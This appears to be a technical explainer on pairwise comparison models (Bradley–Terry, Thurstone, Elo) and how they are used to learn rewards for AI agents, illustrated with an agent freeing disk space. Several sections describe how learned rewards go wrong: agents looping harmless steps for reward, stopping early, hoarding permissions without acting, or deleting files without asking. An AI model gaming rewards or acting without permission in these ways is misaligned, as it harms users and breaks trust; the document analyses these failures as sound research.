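# Limits of pairwise comparison models for learning what people want from agents

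## How comparisons of agent steps become scores

A pairwise comparison model turns many choices between two options into a score for each option. Psychologists began building such models in the 1920s to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting, and chess federations rate players with a similar model. AI developers now use these models to learn what people want from a language model. People pick the better of two outputs, and developers fit a comparison model to those picks and use its scores to train the language model further. They usually choose the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one option to another depends only on the difference between the two options' scores.

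An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes one common type, the computer-use agent, which takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads the screen, moves a pointer, types and delivers a result. Other agents run commands in a terminal or call software tools. A step is one such action or a question to the user. The history of a step is the request, the earlier steps and whatever the computer returned before that step. A trajectory is a whole run from the request to the final result, and a segment is part of a trajectory.

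For example, a user might ask an agent to free disk space. The agent checks the disk, which is nearly full, and finds a large folder that nobody has opened for two years. It can then delete the folder, ask the user before deleting it, or list the largest files. All three steps share the same history, so a person can judge them side by side.

People can choose between two steps without a common scale. They would need one to mark each step out of ten, and they rarely have one. One judge may give a six to a step that another gives an eight, and a single judge's standards can drift over an afternoon. Comparisons also suit work for which nobody has defined success in advance. Kovuru and Jannu point out that in open-ended computer work, whether a result is acceptable often depends on the person who asked for it.

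A comparison gives no information about absolute quality. If deleting the folder and listing files are both poor ideas, a person who must choose still picks one of them. Kovuru and Jannu describe an arena where people compare two agents' trajectories on the same task and can also declare a tie or reject both results. The plain Bradley–Terry model cannot represent either answer, although statisticians have extended it to cover ties.

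### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different days does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer together the most common values of two specimens are, the more often their order will swap, so the rate of swapping measures the distance between them.

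In its complete form the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and d₁ and d₂ are the spreads of the impressions they make. The correlation between the fluctuations in those impressions is r, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of judgments in favour of the first specimen. If every pair has its own correlation, there are more unknowns than observed shares, so the equations cannot be solved for the positions. Thurstone therefore worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all spreads are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = √2 x₁₂ when the common spread is the unit of measurement. The chance that people prefer the first specimen is then Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

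Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less simplified case to be more useful. His original law also concerned a single observer. He thought it safe to pool the judgments of a group if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Anyone who pools many annotators' votes on agent steps makes the same assumption.

The model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 differs from Case V in the shape of the curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each option i has a positive strength π_i, and

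P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

It is usually more convenient to work with the score s_i, the natural logarithm of the strength. The same formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The odds that i is preferred to j are the ratio of their strengths, and the logarithm of the odds is the difference between their scores.

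Suppose that asking the user has a strength of 4, listing the largest files a strength of 2 and deleting the folder a strength of 1. The scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. If 30 people compare each pair and their choices match the model exactly, the data look like this:

| Comparison | Choices for the first option, out of 30 | Preference rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask over list | 20 | 67% | 2 | 0.69 |
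| List over delete | 20 | 67% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Ask over delete | 24 | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |

The log-odds are additive (0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, allowing for rounding), so the third row follows from the other two. Case V is also additive, but on the normal curve, and the same two rates of 67% give 80.5% for the third comparison instead of 80%. Detecting a difference that small would take a very large number of votes. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually produce very similar fits, so the choice of curve seldom determines whether the scores are good. It matters much more that both models put every option on a single line.

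### Recovering the scores from counts

In practice the strengths are unknown and the developer has only the counts. The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. If w_ij is the number of times people chose i over j, the quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood

ℓ(s) = Σ w_ij log σ(s_i − s_j)

with the sum running over every ordered pair. For the counts in the table, equal scores give a log-likelihood of −62.4. Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 give −53.2, and no other differences between scores do better.

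At the maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Asking won 20 + 24 = 44 comparisons, listing won 10 + 20 = 30 and deleting won 10 + 6 = 16. Zermelo found the strengths by repeated correction. Every strength starts at 1. Each correction replaces an option's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two options, divided by the total of their current strengths. For asking, the first correction gives 44/(30/2 + 30/2) = 1.47. If all three strengths are corrected at once and then rescaled so that deleting stays at 1, the strengths of asking, listing and deleting go from 1, 1, 1 to 2.75, 1.88, 1, then to 3.50, 2.04, 1 and 3.76, 2.03, 1, and they settle at 4, 2, 1.

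Ordinary statistical software fits the Bradley-Terry model faster, as a logistic regression. The regression has no intercept, and each comparison is a row of data with +1 in the column for one option and −1 in the column for the other. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* documents a package for fitting the model.

For a given set of pairs and number of comparisons per pair, the fitted scores depend only on each option's total number of wins. If people had chosen asking over listing 25 times out of 30, listing over deleting 25 times, and asking over deleting only 19 times, the totals would again be 44, 30 and 16, and the fitted strengths would again be 4, 2 and 1. The model would predict rates of 67%, 67% and 80% for these choices, but the actual rates would be 83%, 83% and 63%. Counts of 30, 30 and 14 would also give the same scores, even though a majority would then prefer deleting to asking, which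 makes the preferences circular. The scores therefore don't show whether the model fits the data, so a developer has to check its predictions against the results for each pair.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions, so analysts fix the level by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero or, as here, by setting one score to zero. If nobody ever chose to delete the folder, lowering the score for deleting would always raise the likelihood, so no finite score would maximize it. Maximizing the likelihood gives finite scores only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. Kovuru and Jannu use a penalized likelihood. A penalty on extreme scores keeps the estimates finite even when the data do not meet this condition.

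### Luce's axiom and choices from longer menus

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from a general principle about choice. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer. When the axiom holds, each option has a strength, and the chance of choosing it from any menu is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths on the menu. For a menu of two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

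If people could choose among all three disk-space steps, they would choose asking first 4/7 of the time (57%), listing the files 2/7 of the time (29%) and deleting the folder 1/7 of the time (14%). The odds of asking over listing would still be two to one, as they were without the option to delete. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics often find IIA too restrictive, and that researchers still use it largely because it keeps the mathematics manageable. The best-known problem with IIA arises when two options are nearly identical.

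Luce's rule can also be stated in Thurstone's terms. Fang and colleagues describe a version in which a random disturbance is added to each option's score and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the result is Luce's rule. Case V has the same structure but with normal disturbances.

People who compare two steps at a time cannot directly reveal a violation of IIA, because they never see the same two steps alongside other options. The assumption starts to matter when a developer uses scores from these comparisons to predict or guide a choice among many steps, which an agent faces at almost every moment of its run.

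### Elo ratings as a running fit

The physicist Arpad Elo designed a system for the United States Chess Federation to update players' ratings after each event, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) explains how to convert rating differences into winning probabilities and winning percentages back into rating differences. On the usual chess scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the gap of 1.39 between asking and deleting would be about 240 Elo points.

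After a win by i over j, the modern form of the update is

s_i ← s_i + η σ(s_j − s_i) and s_j ← s_j − η σ(s_j − s_i)

The amount σ(s_j − s_i) is the probability the model gave to the opposite result, so an unexpected result moves the scores further than an expected one. The step size η is the K-factor from chess ratings, up to a change of units. Suppose η is 0.1 and the current scores correctly predict that people prefer asking to deleting 80% of the time. When a person prefers asking, the two scores move apart by 0.02 each, and when a person prefers deleting, they move together by 0.08 each. The smaller move happens four times as often, so the scores stay where they are on average.

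Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, explain that the Elo update works because it is one step of stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, meaning a small change to the ratings that makes a single observed result more likely. This holds for the modern, logistic version of Elo. Elo originally used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the original rule is not the corresponding gradient step for Thurstone's model.

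With a fixed step size, the ratings keep fluctuating, and even their long-run average is slightly off. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that, for a version with capped ratings and a small enough step, averages over time still come close to the true values. The ratings also depend on the order of the votes. Kovuru and Jannu's arena design therefore shows judges an Elo-style rating that updates immediately after each vote, but regularly refits the Bradley–Terry model to all admissible votes to produce the public leaderboard. Someone who already has all the comparisons has no reason to use the running version.

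### From a table of scores to a reward model

So far each option has had its own entry in a table. That works for chess players, who meet many times, and for a handful of agents on a leaderboard. It breaks down for agent steps, because the exact history of a step may never occur again. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network r that reads the history h and a proposed step a and outputs a score:

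P(a preferred to b, given h) = σ(r(h, a) − r(h, b))

Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

−log σ(r(h, chosen step) − r(h, rejected step))

over all recorded comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the network scores asking 1.39 above deleting, a person who chose to ask contributes a loss of 0.22, and a person who chose to delete contributes 1.61. The push on the two scores is again proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, just as in Elo's update. Because one network serves every history, it can also score steps that no person has ever compared, and how well it does so depends on the network and its training data as much as on the Bradley–Terry formula.

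For chatbots, h is the prompt and a is the response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on demonstrations, then fit a reward model to pairwise preferences, and finally train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the version trained on demonstrations. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, has no separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the same Bradley–Terry formula and makes the same assumptions.

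If people only ever compare steps that share a history, the network could add a different constant to all the scores for each history without changing the loss. So if asking about the folder scores 3 and a step in an unrelated task scores 2, that is no evidence that people prefer the first step.

A network of this kind is a scalar reward model, which outputs one score for an option and is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment of one option or of several side by side, often with reasoning. A rubric-based reward model checks an option against written criteria and combines the results.

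### What the model assumes, and what that buys

The first assumption, a single scale, is that everything that makes a step better or worse, such as its safety or the time it saves, can be reduced to one quantity. Thurstone (1929) insisted in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that psychologists state this assumption openly, because a measurement "describes only one attribute of the object". Additivity requires the log-odds of asking over deleting to equal those of asking over listing plus those of listing over deleting. This is much stronger than transitivity, which requires only that people who usually prefer asking to listing and listing to deleting also usually prefer asking to deleting. IIA requires the odds between two steps to stay the same when a third is added. Finally, apart from chance, only the recorded inputs may influence the choice. If some judges know that the old folder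 holds the only copy of someone's photographs and the history does not mention it, their votes will lower the score of deletion for a reason the model cannot represent.

Raheja and Pochhi state that people violate the model in practice, citing circular preferences and judges who want different things. The model may still be worth using, because its errors can be too small to change which step ranks highest, and its assumptions make scoring much simpler.

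With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a table that allowed any pattern of preferences would need a separate number for each. The Bradley–Terry model needs only n − 1 numbers, since one of the n scores is fixed by convention. That means two numbers instead of three for the three disk-space steps, and 99 instead of 4,950 for a hundred options. Fang and colleagues describe this as giving up expressive power for parsimony. The restriction also lets a developer predict which option people would prefer in a pair that nobody has compared. If people had judged only asking against listing and listing against deleting, the model would still give asking an 80% chance of being preferred to deleting.

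Each number saved by scoring options instead of pairs adds a prediction that could be false. With three options there is one such prediction, with ten there are 36, and with a hundred there are 4,851. Checking them takes repeated votes on the same pairs. A typical set of agent comparisons has few of those, because many histories occur only once, with one pair of steps and one person's choice between them.

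## Choosing what people compare: a step, a segment or a whole trajectory

Before collecting votes, a developer has to decide how much of an agent's run people will see in each comparison. People can judge single steps, segments of several steps or whole trajectories. The Bradley–Terry formula works for all of these because it needs only two options and a choice between them, but the meaning of the scores depends on the unit and on what people have in mind when they judge it.

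A person who compares two whole trajectories can see that one run freed 40 gigabytes and the other lost somebody's photographs. A person who compares single steps, such as deleting a folder and asking about it, has to imagine the rest of both runs, so their choice reflects both their opinion of the step and their prediction of what follows. A person who compares segments can see some consequences but has to imagine later ones, and the developer has to guess how much weight the person gave to each.

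### Why step scores from different histories do not add up

When people compare only steps that share a history, adding any constant c(h) to all the scores for that history fits their votes equally well. This doesn't matter if the agent uses the scores only to choose among steps at the same point in a run. But reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards along a trajectory, so the constants affect the total.

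Take two histories from the disk-space task. Before the user has said anything about the folder, 80% of people prefer asking to deleting, so asking scores 1.39 and deleting 0. After the user has approved the deletion, 90% prefer deleting to asking again, so deleting scores 2.20 and asking again 0. Now suppose a second network gives the same scores before the user answers, but scores 5 points lower for every step after the approval. The totals for two possible runs are:

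| Run | Original network | Network with 5 subtracted after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then delete once the user approves | 1.39 + 2.20 = 3.59 | 1.39 − 2.80 = −1.41 |
| Delete at once and stop | 0 | 0 |

Both networks fit every vote equally well. An agent that maximized the total would ask first under the original network and delete without permission under the other. In practice a network shares its weights across histories, which limits the values c(h) can take. But the network's design and starting weights, rather than people's votes, determine which value it takes.

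Adding up the scores requires a further assumption, such as that the best available step in every history scores zero. Subtracting the top score in each history then gives deleting a score of −1.39 before the user answers and 0 afterwards, so the run that asks first totals 0 and the run that deletes at once totals −1.39. This works only if people judged each step by how far it fell short of the best one and were equally consistent in every history. The gaps between scores shrink where people vote less consistently, even if just as much is at stake.

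Sums can also go wrong when the scores do share a zero. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for each step of the solution. The rewards came from a model trained on human labels of steps as correct or incorrect. When the rewards were summed, the language model learned to write the opening steps, where it thinks about the problem and scores well, without going on to solve it, and training collapsed almost at once. When the researchers used the lowest step reward instead of the sum, the models reached about the same accuracy as models rewarded for correct final answers, in 30% of the training steps. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the sum because its possible size grows with the number of steps. Taking the minimum would not fix scores learned from step comparisons, though. In the table above, the lowest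 score in the run that asks first is 1.39 under one network and −2.80 under the other, so the ranking of the two runs still flips.

### Partial return and regret

Comparing segments brings different histories into one vote, but it raises the question of what people are judging. The usual assumption is that they judge the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. If R(A) is that sum for segment A,

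P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a segment starts and where it leaves the agent. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V(h) be the highest total reward the agent can still earn from history h onwards. If the results of steps are predictable,

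regret(A) = V(start of A) − [R(A) + V(end of A)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The amount in square brackets is the highest total reward the agent can still get after taking the segment. Regret is therefore the reward the agent has lost, and a segment with no mistakes has zero regret.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the quickest way to free the disk space takes five steps, so V at the start is −5. In one segment, the agent lists the largest files and asks about the old folder, which leaves three steps to go. In the other, it downloads and unpacks a disk-analysis program that it will have to remove later, which leaves seven. Both segments take two steps, so each has a partial return of −2. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the useful segment and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the wasteful one. The partial return model predicts that people choose between the segments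 at random, whereas the regret model predicts that 98% prefer the useful one.

Partial return can even be higher for the worse segment. Knox and colleagues describe a segment that ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second segment's partial return, but the crash happens after the first segment ends, so it isn't counted. The same problem arises when an agent's segment ends just before a script overwrites the user's files.

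When outcomes depend partly on chance, a segment's regret is given by the general formula, the sum of V(h) − Q(h, a) over its steps. Q(h, a) is the expected total reward from taking step a and then acting as well as possible. The difference Q(h, a) − V(h) is the step's advantage, which is zero for the best step and negative for the rest, so regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. If an agent deletes the folder unasked and happens to remove only junk, the partial return may be high, but the decision still has positive regret.

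The partial-return and regret accounts coincide if both segments start from the same history, both run to the end of the task and the results of steps are predictable. The value of the starting point then cancels, and no reward remains to be earned afterward. Two complete attempts at the same request in a controlled test environment meet these conditions. The accounts differ for a single step in the middle of a run. A preference for asking over deleting reflects only the immediate rewards of the two steps under partial return, while under regret it reflects the difference in Q, which also includes the reward expected from the best actions afterward.

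### Which account fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small gains for coins and small losses for roadblocks. After practising, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers dropped anyone who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

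The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. On choices not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made, so regret predicted the choices better than partial return but was still far from explaining them fully. A second analysis gives clearer evidence that people looked beyond the rewards inside the segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

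The researchers also learned rewards from these votes and checked how well a van would do if it followed them. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences for training, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had collected an extra batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it did worse than a van that moved at random.

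The game was small and predictable, and everyone had learned its rewards in advance, which is rarely true of people who judge agents. But the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to spot, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage.

Regret also assumes that judges correctly predict what will happen next. Suppose a judge prefers deleting the folder because they wrongly believe the computer keeps deleted files in a recycle bin. A learning method that assumes regret and uses correct information about the computer would infer that the judge doesn't mind losing the folder. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third account, the bootstrapped return, which adds the partial return to the judge's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. The method learns this estimate separately from the reward, so a false belief about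 recycle bins need not distort the reward.

They tested it with two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when both segments ended on the same square, because the judge's estimate of the future is then the same for both and cancels out. A developer can do the same with agents by pairing segments that reach the same situation by different routes.

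*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to the written reasoning of language models. In its account, which piece of unfinished reasoning people prefer depends on the continuation they expect, and the preference can reverse if they expect a bad one.

### What happens when an advantage serves as a reward

Many developers fit the partial return model without knowing how their judges choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the judges choose by regret, the number fitted for each step estimates that step's advantage. In that case, the developer is passing an advantage to reinforcement learning as if it were a reward.

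This does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best step in every situation has an advantage of zero and every other step has a negative one, so an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, by always taking the best step. Learning is even easier than with the true reward, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good.

Estimated advantages are less safe. If the two segments in each pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's score changes none of the predictions, so the votes don't determine whether the best step scores 0, 0.1 or −0.1. If listing the largest files scores 0.1 and changes nothing on the computer, an agent can list them a hundred times and collect 10 points. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent scores higher by ending the run as soon as it can, even if it hasn't finished the job.

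To test this, Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the estimates as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring step each time. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, the two kinds of agent performed differently in 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which kind would do better. The constant matters only in tasks whose length can vary, which includes nearly all agent tasks.

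Developers can reduce the bias by treating a finished task as a series of further steps that all earn zero, and including those steps in the comparisons. In the experiments, this moved the top score in each situation closer to zero, but not all the way. A simpler solution is to take the highest-scoring step at each point and never add up the scores. Knox and colleagues observe that chatbot developers had in effect been doing this already, because they treated each reply as a complete task. The bias returns when developers train an agent to maximize its total score over many steps.

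The outcome can be much worse if the learned reward is assigned to situations instead of steps. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a case where judges compare single moves from the same situation and choose by bootstrapped return, but the developer fits the partial return model. They prove that, with unlimited data connecting all the situations, the fitted reward equals the judge's valuation of each situation plus a constant. The agent is then rewarded for being close to the goal as well as for reaching it.

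In one example, a waiting state has a reward of 0, a preparatory state has a reward of −1 and a goal has a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before trying again. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward stays in the preparatory state forever, so its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

These results are compatible. An exact advantage measures only how much worse a step is than the best one available, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the best step. But if the agent is rewarded for the value of its position, it can collect that value each time it returns to a good one. Marklund and colleagues proved the severe failure only for their three-state example, but they expect it wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a useful preparatory position is easy to hold. An agent faces similar conditions if it can keep collecting permissions or drafting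 plans without ever acting.

### Getting judges to follow the assumed account

A developer can also keep the same preference model and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They showed some people each segment's partial return or regret, trained others to work it out, and changed only the wording of the question for others. Another group trained on the delivery game and then judged segments from a spaceship game.

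The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended account, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
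| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but developers can do this only when they already know the rewards. Training people is practical, and it worked for both partial return and regret when people stayed in the same game. In the spaceship game, training in regret had no effect. People in that group found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

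Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's choices towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. People may already have been judging the decision-making, since the control group's choices matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments. After training in the delivery game, people taught regret also agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.3 on a 7-point scale) than people taught partial return did (4.2).

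The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people per group. Most made about 50 choices, and the statistical tests treated those choices as independent, so the results look more significant than they should. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the main test of wording. A labelling project that kept such people might see smaller effects.

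Closer agreement between people's votes and a model didn't guarantee a better reward, either. People who had learned to judge by partial return voted that way, but the partial return model often learned poor rewards from their votes. The randomly chosen segments included too few pairs in which one segment finished the task early, and such pairs are needed to determine the constant. Adding 50 of them with artificial votes improved the results.

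For agent steps, the easiest precaution is to ask judges about the quantity that training will use. A developer can ask "Which step is the better decision at this point?" if the agent will pick its next step by score, and "Which run left the user better off?" if the scores are for whole runs. Because the results for wording are weak, the developer should still check a sample of the answers, for example by asking judges to explain them.

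### Choosing a unit and spotting a bad choice

A judge who knows the history can read a step quickly, but covering the steps in a project takes a great many votes. Comparing steps does show which action was wrong. If people prefer asking to deleting, for example, the agent learns that it should have asked. However, the judge cannot see the consequences of each step.

A trajectory comparison shows the consequences of an agent's steps and needs only one vote per pair of runs, although reading two long runs takes time. Judges can agree well on such pairs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators with written criteria reached kappa values of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But if a 30-step run loses, the vote doesn't show which step made it lose.

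Comparing two continuations of a shared history combines some of these strengths. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent takes a different action at some point in an expert's run and completes the task from there. The method automatically pairs the expert's continuation with the agent's, but people could judge similar pairs. A developer could copy the computer's state just before the disk-space decision, have the agent ask in one copy and delete in the other, and show people how both runs ended. Any difference between the runs must arise at or after that decision. A good step can still lose because the agent blundered later, so it helps to repeat each continuation several times.

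If an agent will use scores to choose its next step, it is natural to compare steps that share the same history, using forked runs when the consequences are hard to foresee. If training will reward the whole run, comparing whole trajectories avoids having to add up step scores. Comparing segments makes sense mainly when complete runs are too long to read. These comparisons are easiest to interpret when both segments start from the same history and either finish the task or reach the same situation.

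A poor match between the comparisons and the training often shows in how the agent ends its runs. If it keeps listing files after it has found the old folder, a loop of harmless steps may have a positive total reward. If it stops before freeing any space, the scores for all steps may be too low. If it keeps gathering permissions and deletes nothing, it may be getting rewarded for being in a good position. In each case, the total learned reward can rise during training while the share of completed tasks falls, so a developer should track both.

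Whole-trajectory comparisons also tend to reward risky actions that usually turn out fine. If deleting folders without asking rarely causes visible damage, people will prefer the quicker, reckless run in most comparisons, and the agent will learn to stop asking.

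## Testing for cycles in people's judgments

After choosing what people will compare, a developer can check whether a single scale fits their votes. A cycle is the clearest sign that it doesn't. Suppose most people prefer deleting the old folder to asking about it, most prefer asking to listing the largest files, and most prefer listing the files to deleting the folder. Any set of scores for the three steps must contradict at least one of these majorities.

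Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three options, so a developer only has to check triples. The Bradley–Terry model can go wrong even without a cycle, because it also has to match the preference rates.

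### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of preference rates. Write P(AB) for the share of choices that favour A over B, and suppose that P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three grades:

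- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

If 70% of people prefer asking to listing and 60% prefer listing to deleting, then weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity require at least 50%, 60% and 70% of people, respectively, to prefer asking to deleting. The Bradley–Terry model predicts about 78% in this case, and its predictions always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

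A cycle violates even the weak grade. Data can pass the weak grade but fail the other two, as in the earlier example where 83% of people chose asking over listing and 83% chose listing over deleting, but only 63% chose asking over deleting.

### Counting one judge's circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith (1940) devised a test for a single judge who compares every pair once. It counts circular triads, which are sets of three options where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This table shows one judge's comparisons of five ways to start on the full disk. A 1 means that the judge chose the row's step over the column's.

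| | Ask | List | Clear cache | Move folder | Delete folder | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| List | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear cache | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Move folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Delete folder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

If there are n options and option i wins a_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a_i(a_i − 1)/2

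The first term is the number of possible triples. A triple is not circular exactly when one option beats the other two, and an option with a_i wins does this in a_i(a_i − 1)/2 triples. Here d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2, so there are two circular triples. In one, the judge preferred listing to clearing the cache, clearing the cache to deleting, and deleting to listing. The other consists of listing, moving and deleting.

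The coefficient of consistence compares d with the largest number possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max

With five options the maximum is 5, so this judge scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1.

A coefficient of 0.6 is close to what random choice produces. Three comparisons among three options can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a judge who chooses at random makes a quarter of all triples circular on average. With five options, that is 2.5 circular triads. About 47% of random judges would have two or fewer, and 12% would have none. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make the same point about random choice in general, that a small number of cycles doesn't prove people have stable, transitive preferences. A test with seven options is much more informative, because random choice then produces an average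 of 8.75 circular triads out of 35, and a random judge avoids all cycles only about once in 400 attempts.

The number of cycles is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Both cycles in the table disappear if the judge reverses one answer, the choice of deleting over listing. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes two sets of preferences over 102 options, one with a single cycle and the other with 100, that are each one reversal away from a perfect order. A developer can use the count to find judges who are guessing, but needs repeated votes to learn whether the preferences themselves are cyclic.

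### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles by offering students five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, ending with gamble e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The average payout rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. The cards printed the prize as a number but showed the probability as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge.

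Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series but preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violation was significant for five of them under his test.

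Tversky's explanation was that the students used different attributes to decide different pairs. When two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, they ignored that difference and took the larger prize. When the chances were far apart, they took the likelier win. One student described doing this but doubted it would lead to inconsistent choices. Theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. People who follow it choose by the more important attribute unless the difference is too small to matter, and then they choose by the next attribute.

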